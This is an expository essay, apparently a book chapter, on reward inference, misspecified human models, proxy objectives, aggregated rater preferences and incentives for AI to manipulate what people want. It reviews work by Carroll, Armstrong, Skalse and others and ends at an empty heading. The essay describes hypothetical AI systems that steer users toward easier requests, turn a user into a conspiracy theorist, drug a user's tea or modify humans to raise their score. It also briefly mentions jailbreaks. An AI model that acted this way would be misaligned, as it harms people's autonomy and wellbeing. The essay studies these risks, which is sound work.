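Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), compared the harm done by being wrong about a person's biases with the harm done by the biases themselves. Their program inferred rewards from simulated people with various irrationalities, sometimes using the correct model of the irrationality and sometimes assuming noisy rationality with $\beta=10$. The wrong assumption did far more damage than any difference between the irrationalities. In one grid, a short-sighted person can see only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. The noisy-choice model doesn't account for short sight, so it infers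 that the nearer reward must be worth at least nearly as much as the other.

When the program knew the bias, irrational behaviour was sometimes *more* informative than perfect behaviour. Ruth's snack choices are a simple example. If she always took the better snack, her choices would show which one she prefers but not by how much. Because she wavers and takes it only 80% of the time, we can convert that rate into a gap of 1.39, although the conversion is only as good as our theory of how she wavers.

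A 2019 study by Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan and two colleagues tried to learn a theory of people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks, instead of assuming one. According to a later paper by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, the study concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as the theorem on planners and rewards would suggest. Some of that knowledge can be modest. Alice's second program was given a list of two possible biases and worked out the rest, but somebody had to think of procrastination first. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) says he has since become less keen on inferring values from people with unknown biases. In the discussion under the essay, he says that if an AI's way of inferring preferences from behaviour is inaccurate, which he thinks quite likely, the AI will learn some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results.

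### How much does a small error cost?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model makes an AI slightly wrong or completely wrong about what people want. Two groups have studied this mathematically and reached different conclusions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* by proving that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in what a program infers the person wants. The result holds for any task where actions vary continuously, any set of observations, and any assumed model of the person. In each case, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible.

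In a version of their example, Ruth can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the program has to infer which end she likes. She likes the low end, but people who do are a billion times more likely than the program's formula implies to choose a setting in one microscopic interval around 0.9. If the interval is small enough, they still hardly ever choose a setting there, so the formula describes their behavior almost perfectly. But if the program's only observation of Ruth is 0.9, it will infer that she likes the high end.

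As Hong and colleagues point out, this person is a contrivance, with a quirk at exactly the observed action. They then prove a more encouraging result for people who behave more smoothly. Write $\theta^*$ for the numbers that describe the person's true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ for the program's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\times\,(\text{average divergence between the model and the person})$$

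where the divergence measures how far apart their probabilities for each action are, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. If someone halves the error in the model, the guaranteed limit on the error in the reward halves too. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has already moved from vanilla to chocolate can't move back. That sounds harmless, but the paper includes a simple navigation task that breaks it.

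The experiments fit the encouraging result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and a program had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect flying got the location wrong. As the researchers mixed more of the real human flying into the model, the error shrank steadily. This is good evidence that better models help when what people want is a single number that the researchers already know.

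Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error in a reward function as a distance between numbers. A reward of 0.01 for biscuits is very close to −0.01, but an assistant maximising the first would serve biscuits and one maximising the second would withhold them. They use a measure that is 0 when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order, 0.5 when the two are almost unrelated, and 1 when they are as far apart as possible.

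On this measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards can guarantee a small error, however slightly the observed behaviour differs from what the model predicts. In the biscuit example with $\beta=1$, the noisy-choice formula gives 50.25% biscuits for a reward difference of 0.01 and 49.75% for −0.01. A tiny disturbance in the data can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which counts as the largest possible error. But Ruth hardly cares which snack she gets, and the measure doesn't account for the size of the stakes, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

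Skalse and Abate's result on discounting is harder to dismiss. The reward function described earlier gives Ruth a bonus for entering the kitchen and a penalty for leaving, which cancel out. Suppose the bonus is 990 and the penalty is 1,000. If she discounts the next step by a factor of 0.99, the visit is worth $990-0.99\times 1000=0$, so adding this reward to her other wants doesn't change what she does. A program that assumes 0.99 therefore can't detect this reward from her behaviour. But if Ruth really discounts by 0.98, the visit is worth $990-980=10$ to her, and an assistant acting on this reward would send her in and out of the kitchen all day. The example works for any gap between the two factors, because a bigger penalty makes up for a smaller gap. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.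 The same holds for any error about what a person's actions lead to. Studies of how steeply people discount the future have produced a wide range of estimates, so such mistakes are realistic. An error about $\beta$, however, doesn't change the ranking. With $\beta=2$, the biscuit's advantage is 0.69 instead of 1.39, but the biscuit still ranks higher.

Hong and colleagues also studied a wrong discount factor, but they found a limit on the damage it can do. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's mostly because they assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the kitchen reward from the start, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every reward function. The limit can also be very loose. For a person with five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, which excludes almost nothing. The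 actual errors in the experiments were far smaller.

Designers could forbid absurd rewards such as the 1,000-point kitchen. Skalse and Abate agree that this might avoid some of their results, provided the true reward function isn't among those forbidden. So far, small errors have been mostly harmless in small tasks whose designers knew roughly what people might want. There is no guarantee that such errors will be harmless when designers don't know this.

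### Wants that the model leaves out

Even if a model correctly accounts for a person's mistakes, it can leave out things that the person cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions any such omission is eventually ruinous.

In their set-up, the world has $L$ attributes, and the person wants more of each. Designers give the machine a proxy, a score that depends on only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. As long as an attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. So if the machine ever reaches a steady state, every missing attribute is at its minimum.

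Suppose Ruth's assistant has ten hours a day to divide between cooking and cleaning. The quality of each is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps less than the last, and Ruth's utility is the sum of the two. The assistant's score counts only the cooking.

| Hours cooking | Hours cleaning | Assistant's score | Ruth's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
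| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first the crude score works well. The house was spotless and the food was poor, so moving hours into cooking is just what Ruth would want. Past the halfway point, moving more hours starts to hurt her, and the last step lowers her utility by 2.29 units while raising the assistant's score by about 0.01. Designers who checked only the early stages would see the score and Ruth's utility rising together.

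The theorem requires three conditions. First, resources must be limited, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Second, trading one attribute for another must eventually do more harm than good. Formally, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good must form a compact set, which implies that the set is bounded. This is usually the result of diminishing returns. Third, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough to matter. If the assistant's contract guaranteed one hour of cleaning a day, for example, Ruth would end up with 2.20, where she started. When the first two conditions hold and nothing stops the missing attribute from falling, her utility eventually drops below any given level. This happens whichever attributes the designers chose and however the machine optimises.

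Those conditions fit some real systems better than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content, where advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community compete for users' limited attention. They find that optimising for any two of the four eventually makes things worse overall. The model is less useful for cases where attributes support each other, as when better meals also improve Ruth's sleep. It also assumes that the machine pushes its score as high as it can go, which few systems do.

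One remedy considered in the paper is to limit the optimisation. If the machine must leave every attribute missing from its score exactly as it was, any gain in the score is a real gain. Ruth's assistant, for example, could not get extra hours for cooking by cutting back on cleaning. But designers would have to specify many attributes to protect, and they left these out of the score because they couldn't list them. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world instead, but according to the paper, this is likely to remain hard to do robustly.

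The other remedy is to keep changing what the assistant is scored on. At the start, one more hour of cooking is worth about 0.69 units to Ruth and one more hour of cleaning about 0.11, so the score should count cooking. At five hours each, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and she should stop the assistant or change its instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can get steady improvement by always picking the attributes that matter most at the moment. Combining the two remedies, so that the machine trades the least valuable attribute for the most valuable and leaves the others alone, leads to the best achievable state.

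These results are useful, but they hold only if Ruth notices how every attribute is doing, knows how much each matters to her, and steps in before the machine has gone too far. The machine must also not waste resources or interfere with her instructions. If it can waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Ruth also hasn't worked out that the coffee keeps her awake, and she can't add sleep to the score without knowing that the assistant affects it.

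### One score for many raters

The reward models used to train chatbots simplify people in another way. They usually learn from many raters and give each answer a single score, as if all the ratings came from one slightly inconsistent person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they were following, or what mood they were in.

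They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students on low incomes. Suppose that 80% of users prefer answers without it and gain 1 unit each from leaving it out, while the other 20% lose 20 units each because they don't find out how to pay for college. Leaving it out then causes an average loss of $0.2\times 20-0.8\times 1=3.2$ units per user. But the ratings show only that 80% of comparisons favored the answer without the grant, so the reward model scores that answer $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ higher. This is the same number as in the example of Ruth's biscuits, because the formula doesn't distinguish one person who wavers from a crowd that splits four to one.

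With more than two answers, the result depends on a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard training method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot why she sleeps badly. Answer A tells her to give up coffee, B tells her to drink less of it, and C tells her to buy a new pillow. From best to worst, three raters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

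| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters put A first, so it beats each of the others head to head, yet the reward model gives B the highest score. Perhaps it should, since nobody ranks B last. But if the company had never generated the answer about the pillow, A would have won three to two. The winner between two serious answers therefore depends on how many silly ones the raters also saw.

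Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like A pretend to prefer the pillow to B, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have this kind of incentive to misreport.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, concludes more broadly that every method of learning from pooled preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution against taking the comparison with voting too literally. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce an enormous range of related answers, and that range changes during training.

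Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that preserve disagreement between raters instead of averaging it away. The models predict a distribution of scores for each answer, and a wide distribution suggests that a hidden factor divides the raters. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard each had used. The method identified cases where the two standards conflict. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, exploit that conflict. When the researchers penalised answers with a wide spread of scores, the reward model gave jailbroken answers the higher score much less often.

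For the college chatbot, a wide spread would at least show the company that its users disagree about the Pell Grant. To find out that one side has twenty times as much to lose, the company would have to ask the students, because a rater who picks one answer over another records only which is better.

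## Would the AI gain by getting people to ask for easy things?

An AI whose score counts satisfied requests will often gain by getting people to ask for easier things. In the last section, the models of people were too simple, but the people themselves stayed the same. Ruth's assistant can also change what she asks for, as it did when it ruined her soufflés. It didn't plan that change, but an assistant that plans ahead could cause the same change on purpose to raise its score.

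*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the underlying conflict in agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent will act on different values later, but it acts on its current values now, which gives it a motive to manipulate what people teach it.

### The house and the shelf

Armstrong also wrote "satisfy human preferences" as a formula. Take every goal $u$ that the AI might pursue, and let $A(u)$ be 1 if the person agrees that the AI should maximise $u$, and 0 if she doesn't. The score is then

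$$\sum_u A(u)\,u$$

Suppose Ruth's assistant could pursue two goals, each scored from 0 to 1. It can score at most 0.6 on cleaning the whole house, because the house is large, but it can easily score 1.0 on dusting one shelf. If Ruth wants the house cleaned and nothing will change her mind, the assistant cleans the house and scores 0.6. If it can talk her into settling for the shelf, it can score 1.0, so an assistant that maximises its score will talk her into it.

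Suppose the designers measure the house from 0 to 2 instead. The assistant's best possible house score is then 1.2, which beats 1.0, so it will steer Ruth toward the house, although neither the house nor Ruth has changed. Adding half a point to every original house score instead has the same effect, because the best score becomes 1.1. If the assistant had no influence over Ruth, it would clean the house as well as it could on any of these scales.

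Armstrong thought designers might be able to use this difference to detect manipulation. They could change the scales and check whether people end up wanting different things, which would mean the AI is steering them.

The test would catch an AI that turns people into fanatics for one goal, because changing the scale changes which goal it picks. But Armstrong realised that the AI could also make a person agree to anything it suggests.

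| What Ruth agrees to | Best score | Best score with the house scale doubled |
|---|---|---|
| The house only | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The shelf only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everything | 1.6 | 2.2 |

On both scales, the assistant does best when Ruth agrees to everything. She therefore ends up wanting the same things on either scale, and the test detects no problem. Most other scales give the same result, because agreeing to one more goal can't lower the highest possible total as long as no goal scores below zero.

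Another remedy is to tie the score to something the AI can't change. *reward function learning the value function* contrasts a learning process that the agent can influence with looking up the right answer on a read-only list. If the right goal is whatever Ruth wrote on a slip of paper an hour ago, the assistant can only read it, but if the goal is whatever the slip will say in an hour, the assistant can change what it says. Armstrong therefore considered scoring an AI by what people would have wanted if it had left them alone, but he wasn't sure how to define that.

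People often have no settled view until somebody asks. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey of Americans in which 36% agreed to let communist journalists report freely from the United States, and 66% then agreed to the same freedom for American journalists in the Soviet Union. When the interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. An assistant that chose the order of the questions could double the support for communist reporters without telling anyone anything new. It couldn't simply ignore views shaped in this way, because many people would otherwise have no view on the matter for it to satisfy.

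### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most alignment methods assume that each person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) instead uses a reward function that can change, written $R_\theta(s,a)$. Here $\theta$ is the person's *cognitive state*, meaning everything in her head that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her beliefs, moods and tastes. Each action $a$ can change both the outside situation $s$ and $\theta$. The paper calls this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, after the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has a single reward function.

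In their opening example, a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied with a routine that might have horrified her at the start.

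Their main example is small enough to solve by hand. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self or leaves him there. These are the points that each version of Bob gives to each action:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
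| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them, even when he has become ordinary Bob. No policy is best by both standards, so designers have to decide whose standard to use.

Suppose they add up Bob's reactions as he has them:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

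Here $\theta_t$ is Bob's cognitive state at step $t$, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its reward. Ordinary Bob gives the first conspiracy theory a score of −100. After that, Bob is a conspiracy theorist and gives a score of 100 every time.

| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
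| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influence becomes the better plan at three steps, and its lead grows by 90 points with every further step. Plans that mix the two actions do no better. Recommender systems trained to maximise total clicks have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

This objective therefore has an influence incentive once the horizon reaches three steps. The AI doesn't have to intend the influence or even represent it. If designers rewarded an AI purely for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people's tastes, Carroll and colleagues would still say it had an influence incentive.

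One defense of what the AI does to Bob is that, if the scores of 100 are accurate, he is enjoying himself far more than before, and perhaps ordinary Bob should be pleased for him. This assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption even for a single person at different times. Ordinary Bob can't solve the problem by objecting more strongly, because if he raised his objection to match the horizon, the conspiracy theorist could raise his enthusiasm in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

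The same objective can also overrule a person whose selves all agree. Suppose the assistant can slip a mild sedative into Ruth's tea. When she is alert, she gives plain tea 5 points and drugged tea 0. When she is sedated, everything seems better, and she gives plain tea 25 and drugged tea 20. She prefers plain tea in both states, but two plain cups score $5+5=10$, while a drugged cup followed by a plain one scores $0+25=25$. The numbers come from Carroll and colleagues, who think an AI should respect a preference that all of a person's selves share.

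### When does influence pay?

Bob's numbers are extreme, but much smaller gains can create the same incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible reward functions, in a finite setting where every action has a predictable result. The AI can move her from the first cognitive state, $\theta_0$, to the second, $\theta_1$, but not back. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the long run, as she judges it at the time. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$,

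$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_1) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0}\, \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

where $s_0$ is the starting situation, $s'$ is the situation just after the influence, and $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never influence her. Then, for every long enough horizon, all the best policies influence her. In other words, if she would give higher average scores after the change than any policy could earn without it, changing her eventually pays.

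The reason is that the cost of changing her is paid once, while the advantage keeps adding up. Suppose a Ruth who likes omelettes best would give 0.1 points a day more than the Ruth who wants soufflés, and converting her costs 50 points in disappointing dinners. The conversion breaks even after 500 days, and an assistant that plans over ten years would go ahead with it. (Bob falls just outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar.)

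The theorem describes the best policies, which a real system might never find. It would have to happen to influence people during training and connect that influence to a reward that arrives much later. Carroll and colleagues say it is an open question whether commercial recommenders discover harmful strategies of this kind. Researchers have begun to look for manipulation in trained language models.

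### Why changing the horizon is not enough

The simplest response is to shorten the horizon. With a horizon of one or two steps, the AI leaves Bob alone. It also can't learn any form of influence that takes longer than its horizon, such as months of gradual persuasion.

Clickbait is a counterexample. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in the feed. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 3 points and real news 2, but after one piece of clickbait she is disillusioned and gives news 1 and clickbait 0. An AI with a horizon of one step serves the clickbait. Over ten steps, clickbait followed by nine items of news scores 12, while ten items of news score 20, so an AI with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

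Even then, the AI may still have the incentive at the end of its plan. If it counts only ten steps, its best plan is to serve nine items of news and then clickbait, which earns 21 points because the plan ends before the disillusioned user can score anything. An AI that makes a new ten-step plan at every step never reaches the end of one, so it keeps serving news.

Bob is safe only if the AI plans at most two steps ahead, and the news reader is safe only if it plans at least two. An AI that planned two steps ahead, making a new plan each time, would treat both of them well, but only because of the numbers in these examples. If the news reader's disappointment took ten steps to set in, the AI would have to plan far enough ahead to include it, and would then turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

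A real feed can influence people in many ways, on different timescales. Carroll and colleagues imagine a company that lengthens its system's planning horizon to get rid of clickbait, which lets the system learn how to make users addicted. They also construct an artificial case in which influence is the best plan exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system looks, either. In 2016, YouTube's recommender was designed to increase watch time over a whole session. Software that picks one video at a time by this measure doesn't plan, but it still learns which videos tend to lead to long sessions. If engineers repeatedly deploy it, collect new data and retrain it, it may come to behave as if it planned. Carroll and colleagues report, from anecdotal evidence, that some recommender engineers are aware of this argument.

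### Whose judgement should count?

Since no horizon is safe in general, designers also have to choose which version of a person does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the best policy does with Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is three steps or more | Moves people into states in which they give higher scores |
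| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Makes him a conspiracy theorist even if the horizon is one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks in early wants, or pushes people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for better wants that the AI could help her form, and can still push her into a life she hates |
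| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter the course of her wants | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Leaves ordinary Bob alone, but keeps a conspiracy theorist supplied | Serves clickbait and gives up planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, picked by the designers | Depends on which Bob they pick | The designers may pick badly, and the AI may still change the person |
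| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate people, though it is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight. With a horizon of a single step, the AI gets 10 points from ordinary Bob if it does nothing, but 100 if it converts him to a conspiracy theory, because the converted Bob is the one who looks back and awards the points.

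The usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective. A rater reads two complete answers and then picks one, so she judges a persuasive answer after it has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues also list this method under myopic reward, presumably because the chatbot usually gets its reward for one reply at a time. They acknowledge that these comparisons with real systems are loose.

Once the designers have chosen one of the eight objectives in the table, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the description of the situation includes everything that has happened so far. But the proof works for all eight, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

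### How a person's first answer can trap her

Scoring an AI by what a person wanted at the start seems safe, since changing her wants doesn't change how the AI is scored. Designers could do this by training a reward model of Ruth once, then training her assistant to maximise its score from that model over many conversations.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn what he wants. The highest-scoring policy is to keep him that way. If he happens to recover, leaving him alone scores −100 and drawing him back in scores 100, so the AI does the latter. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his wants every month wouldn't necessarily help, because each month the designers would be asking a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm to a patient who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he signs up. It might encourage that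 thinking long after he would otherwise have begun to question it.

Lock-in can mean keeping people away from harmless new experiences. Overcooked is a video game in which players put onions into pots and deliver finished soups to a counter. Carroll and colleagues imagine a human player who at first enjoys only delivering soups but gradually comes to like whatever she does. A robot partner scored by her initial tastes has an incentive to stop her from picking up an onion, because she might come to enjoy it and then deliver fewer soups. If the robot is instead scored by her tastes at each moment, it gains by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. Each soup takes three onions and one delivery, so someone who loves onions can get up to two more points of enjoyment per soup than someone who loves deliveries.

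Scoring an AI by people's initial wants can also give it a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. An assistant that scores itself by this ambition would push him into poetry. Once Derek is a poet, he hates it and rates it at −10 points a step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores itself by his old ambition. Scoring by natural shifts gives the same result, since without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and never tested it.

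### Giving every version a veto

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the one that Carroll and colleagues designed to allow good influence without deciding which of a person's selves is right. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta$$

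Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. A reader of *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* mentioned a legend that the ancient Sumerians had a similar rule and went ahead with a major decision only if they agreed to it both drunk and sober.

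With Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the AI does nothing and −100 to one with a conspiracy theory. He therefore scores any plan that includes a conspiracy theory at least 110 points below inaction, and he vetoes it. The conspiracy theorist version of Bob would gain 200 points from the same step, but one version's gain can't outweigh another's veto.

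That is probably the right result for Bob, but Diana's case is harder. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates these nudges −100. Energised Diana rates them 100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, so under ParetoUD the trainer must leave her on the couch, although many people would want it to get her moving.

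This is a problem for any objective that uses only the numbers. Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, so an AI following such an objective must either influence both of them or leave both alone. Designers could add information to the description, such as whether the person's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that this could distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers can write down everything relevant for a system that deals with millions of people and topics. Someone would also have to decide that truth matters here and a good mood doesn't.

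The veto rule selects the default action in four of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples. In the fifth, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three. Every version of him rates this plan at least as highly as doing nothing, so no version vetoes it. But his own rating of his days falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries and still misses his target. The rule seems too lax here, though it is too strict for Diana. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the plan is acceptable.

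The veto also depends on what counts as doing nothing. This is harder to define for a news feed, which has to put something at the top, than for a personal trainer, who can stay silent. If Ruth's assistant did nothing, she would have no groceries. Her "natural" wants would then be those of a woman who does her own shopping, which is an odd standard for judging which shop the assistant should use.

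### Help that changes what people want

A flat ban on influencing what people want would forbid some of the best help people get. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that many institutions deliberately shape what people want. Schools try to develop fairness, self-control and tolerance. Public health services try to make people want to smoke less, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation helped create the desire to smoke. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about AI teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be to change people.

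An assistant may not be able to avoid influencing people altogether. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak. Patients also like a treatment more when a doctor describes its results in terms of survival rather than deaths, even though the probabilities are the same. An assistant that asks Ruth to choose between two dinners, or calls one light and the other small, has already influenced her a little.

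The most valuable thing the assistant could do for Ruth might be to tell her that the coffee is keeping her awake. If she believes it, she may stop asking for coffee at eight. This can count as influence in the model of Carroll and colleagues, because a cognitive state includes beliefs. They think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, but current methods of learning what people want don't separate the two. An assistant told to keep Ruth's learned reward function on its natural course might therefore have to keep quiet about her sleep.

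The assistant could also end the requests by making terrible coffee for a week. Either way, its records would show that Ruth used to ask for coffee and now doesn't, even though in one case she learned something true and decided for herself and in the other she gave up. A score that counts only requests and how well the assistant met them can't reflect this difference. The model of Carroll and colleagues captures it only indirectly, since its reward functions rate what the AI does and can't directly express a person's wishes about how their own wants should change.

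They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count. A good teacher changes her students' tastes, and few complain. But people judge influence partly by its method, and that may work less well for AI. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that most of us see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with, while most of us object to brainwashing. He asks what happens when the conversation and the brainwashing are the same thing. He notes that no human can yet overwhelm most people in ten minutes, so we have never needed a limit on friendly conversation. If an assistant became that persuasive, a rule allowing it only to talk politely to Ruth would do little to protect her.

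## Whose wants count, and could the AI supply easier people?

An AI told to satisfy everybody's wants also needs a rule for what counts as a person with wants, which Ruth's assistant didn't need because it served only her. If the AI can make new people, or things that its rule mistakes for people, making them may raise its score faster than helping anyone who already exists. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asks whether a very powerful system should count children, animals, future people and past people, but leaves those questions open. The argument about making new people is a thought experiment about objectives. No existing system can make minds to order, and nobody scores one on the wishes of the whole world.

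### Mannequins and smiley faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed building superintelligent machines that love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't.

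Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought such a machine would be fatal. A drug that made everyone smile would satisfy the recogniser, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it was able to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in an email headed *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world that would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. As an example, he said that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but has never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

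In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard also argued, in an email to Yudkowsky (2006), that recognisers will be more accurate than people by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the AI doesn't get to look over its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. A young AI couldn't make molecular faces, so nobody would have taught it that they don't count as smiles, and by the time it could make them, it would be too late to teach it.

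Hibbard is right that a capable AI could tell the difference, but that doesn't help if its reward comes from a recogniser that can't. In the 2001 proposal, "relatively simple machines" did the recognising. A much better recogniser would reduce the risk, but it would have to correctly classify objects that its trainers had never seen and that the AI had picked because they scored well.

Soares restates the objection without relying on smiley faces. This version describes a possible world by three numbers: how many human-shaped objects seem to be happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. For most of history these objects have been people, about two metres tall, who matter a good deal. The recogniser's score depends only on how many there are, and the easiest way to get more is to make them small and simple, at which point they no longer matter. Designers could require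 the smiles to come from real humans, but then the AI might drug people. If they also banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. None of these patches would stop the AI from seeking the highest count.

Soares is not quite right to say, in a footnote, that Hibbard has since acknowledged this flaw. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still regards the smiley-face claim as mistaken. The error he admits is that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. A more accurate recogniser wouldn't prevent this, since the modified humans really would be satisfied. Nor would it stop an AI from leaving existing people as they are and making new ones who are easier to please.

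### Ten people and a billion easy minds

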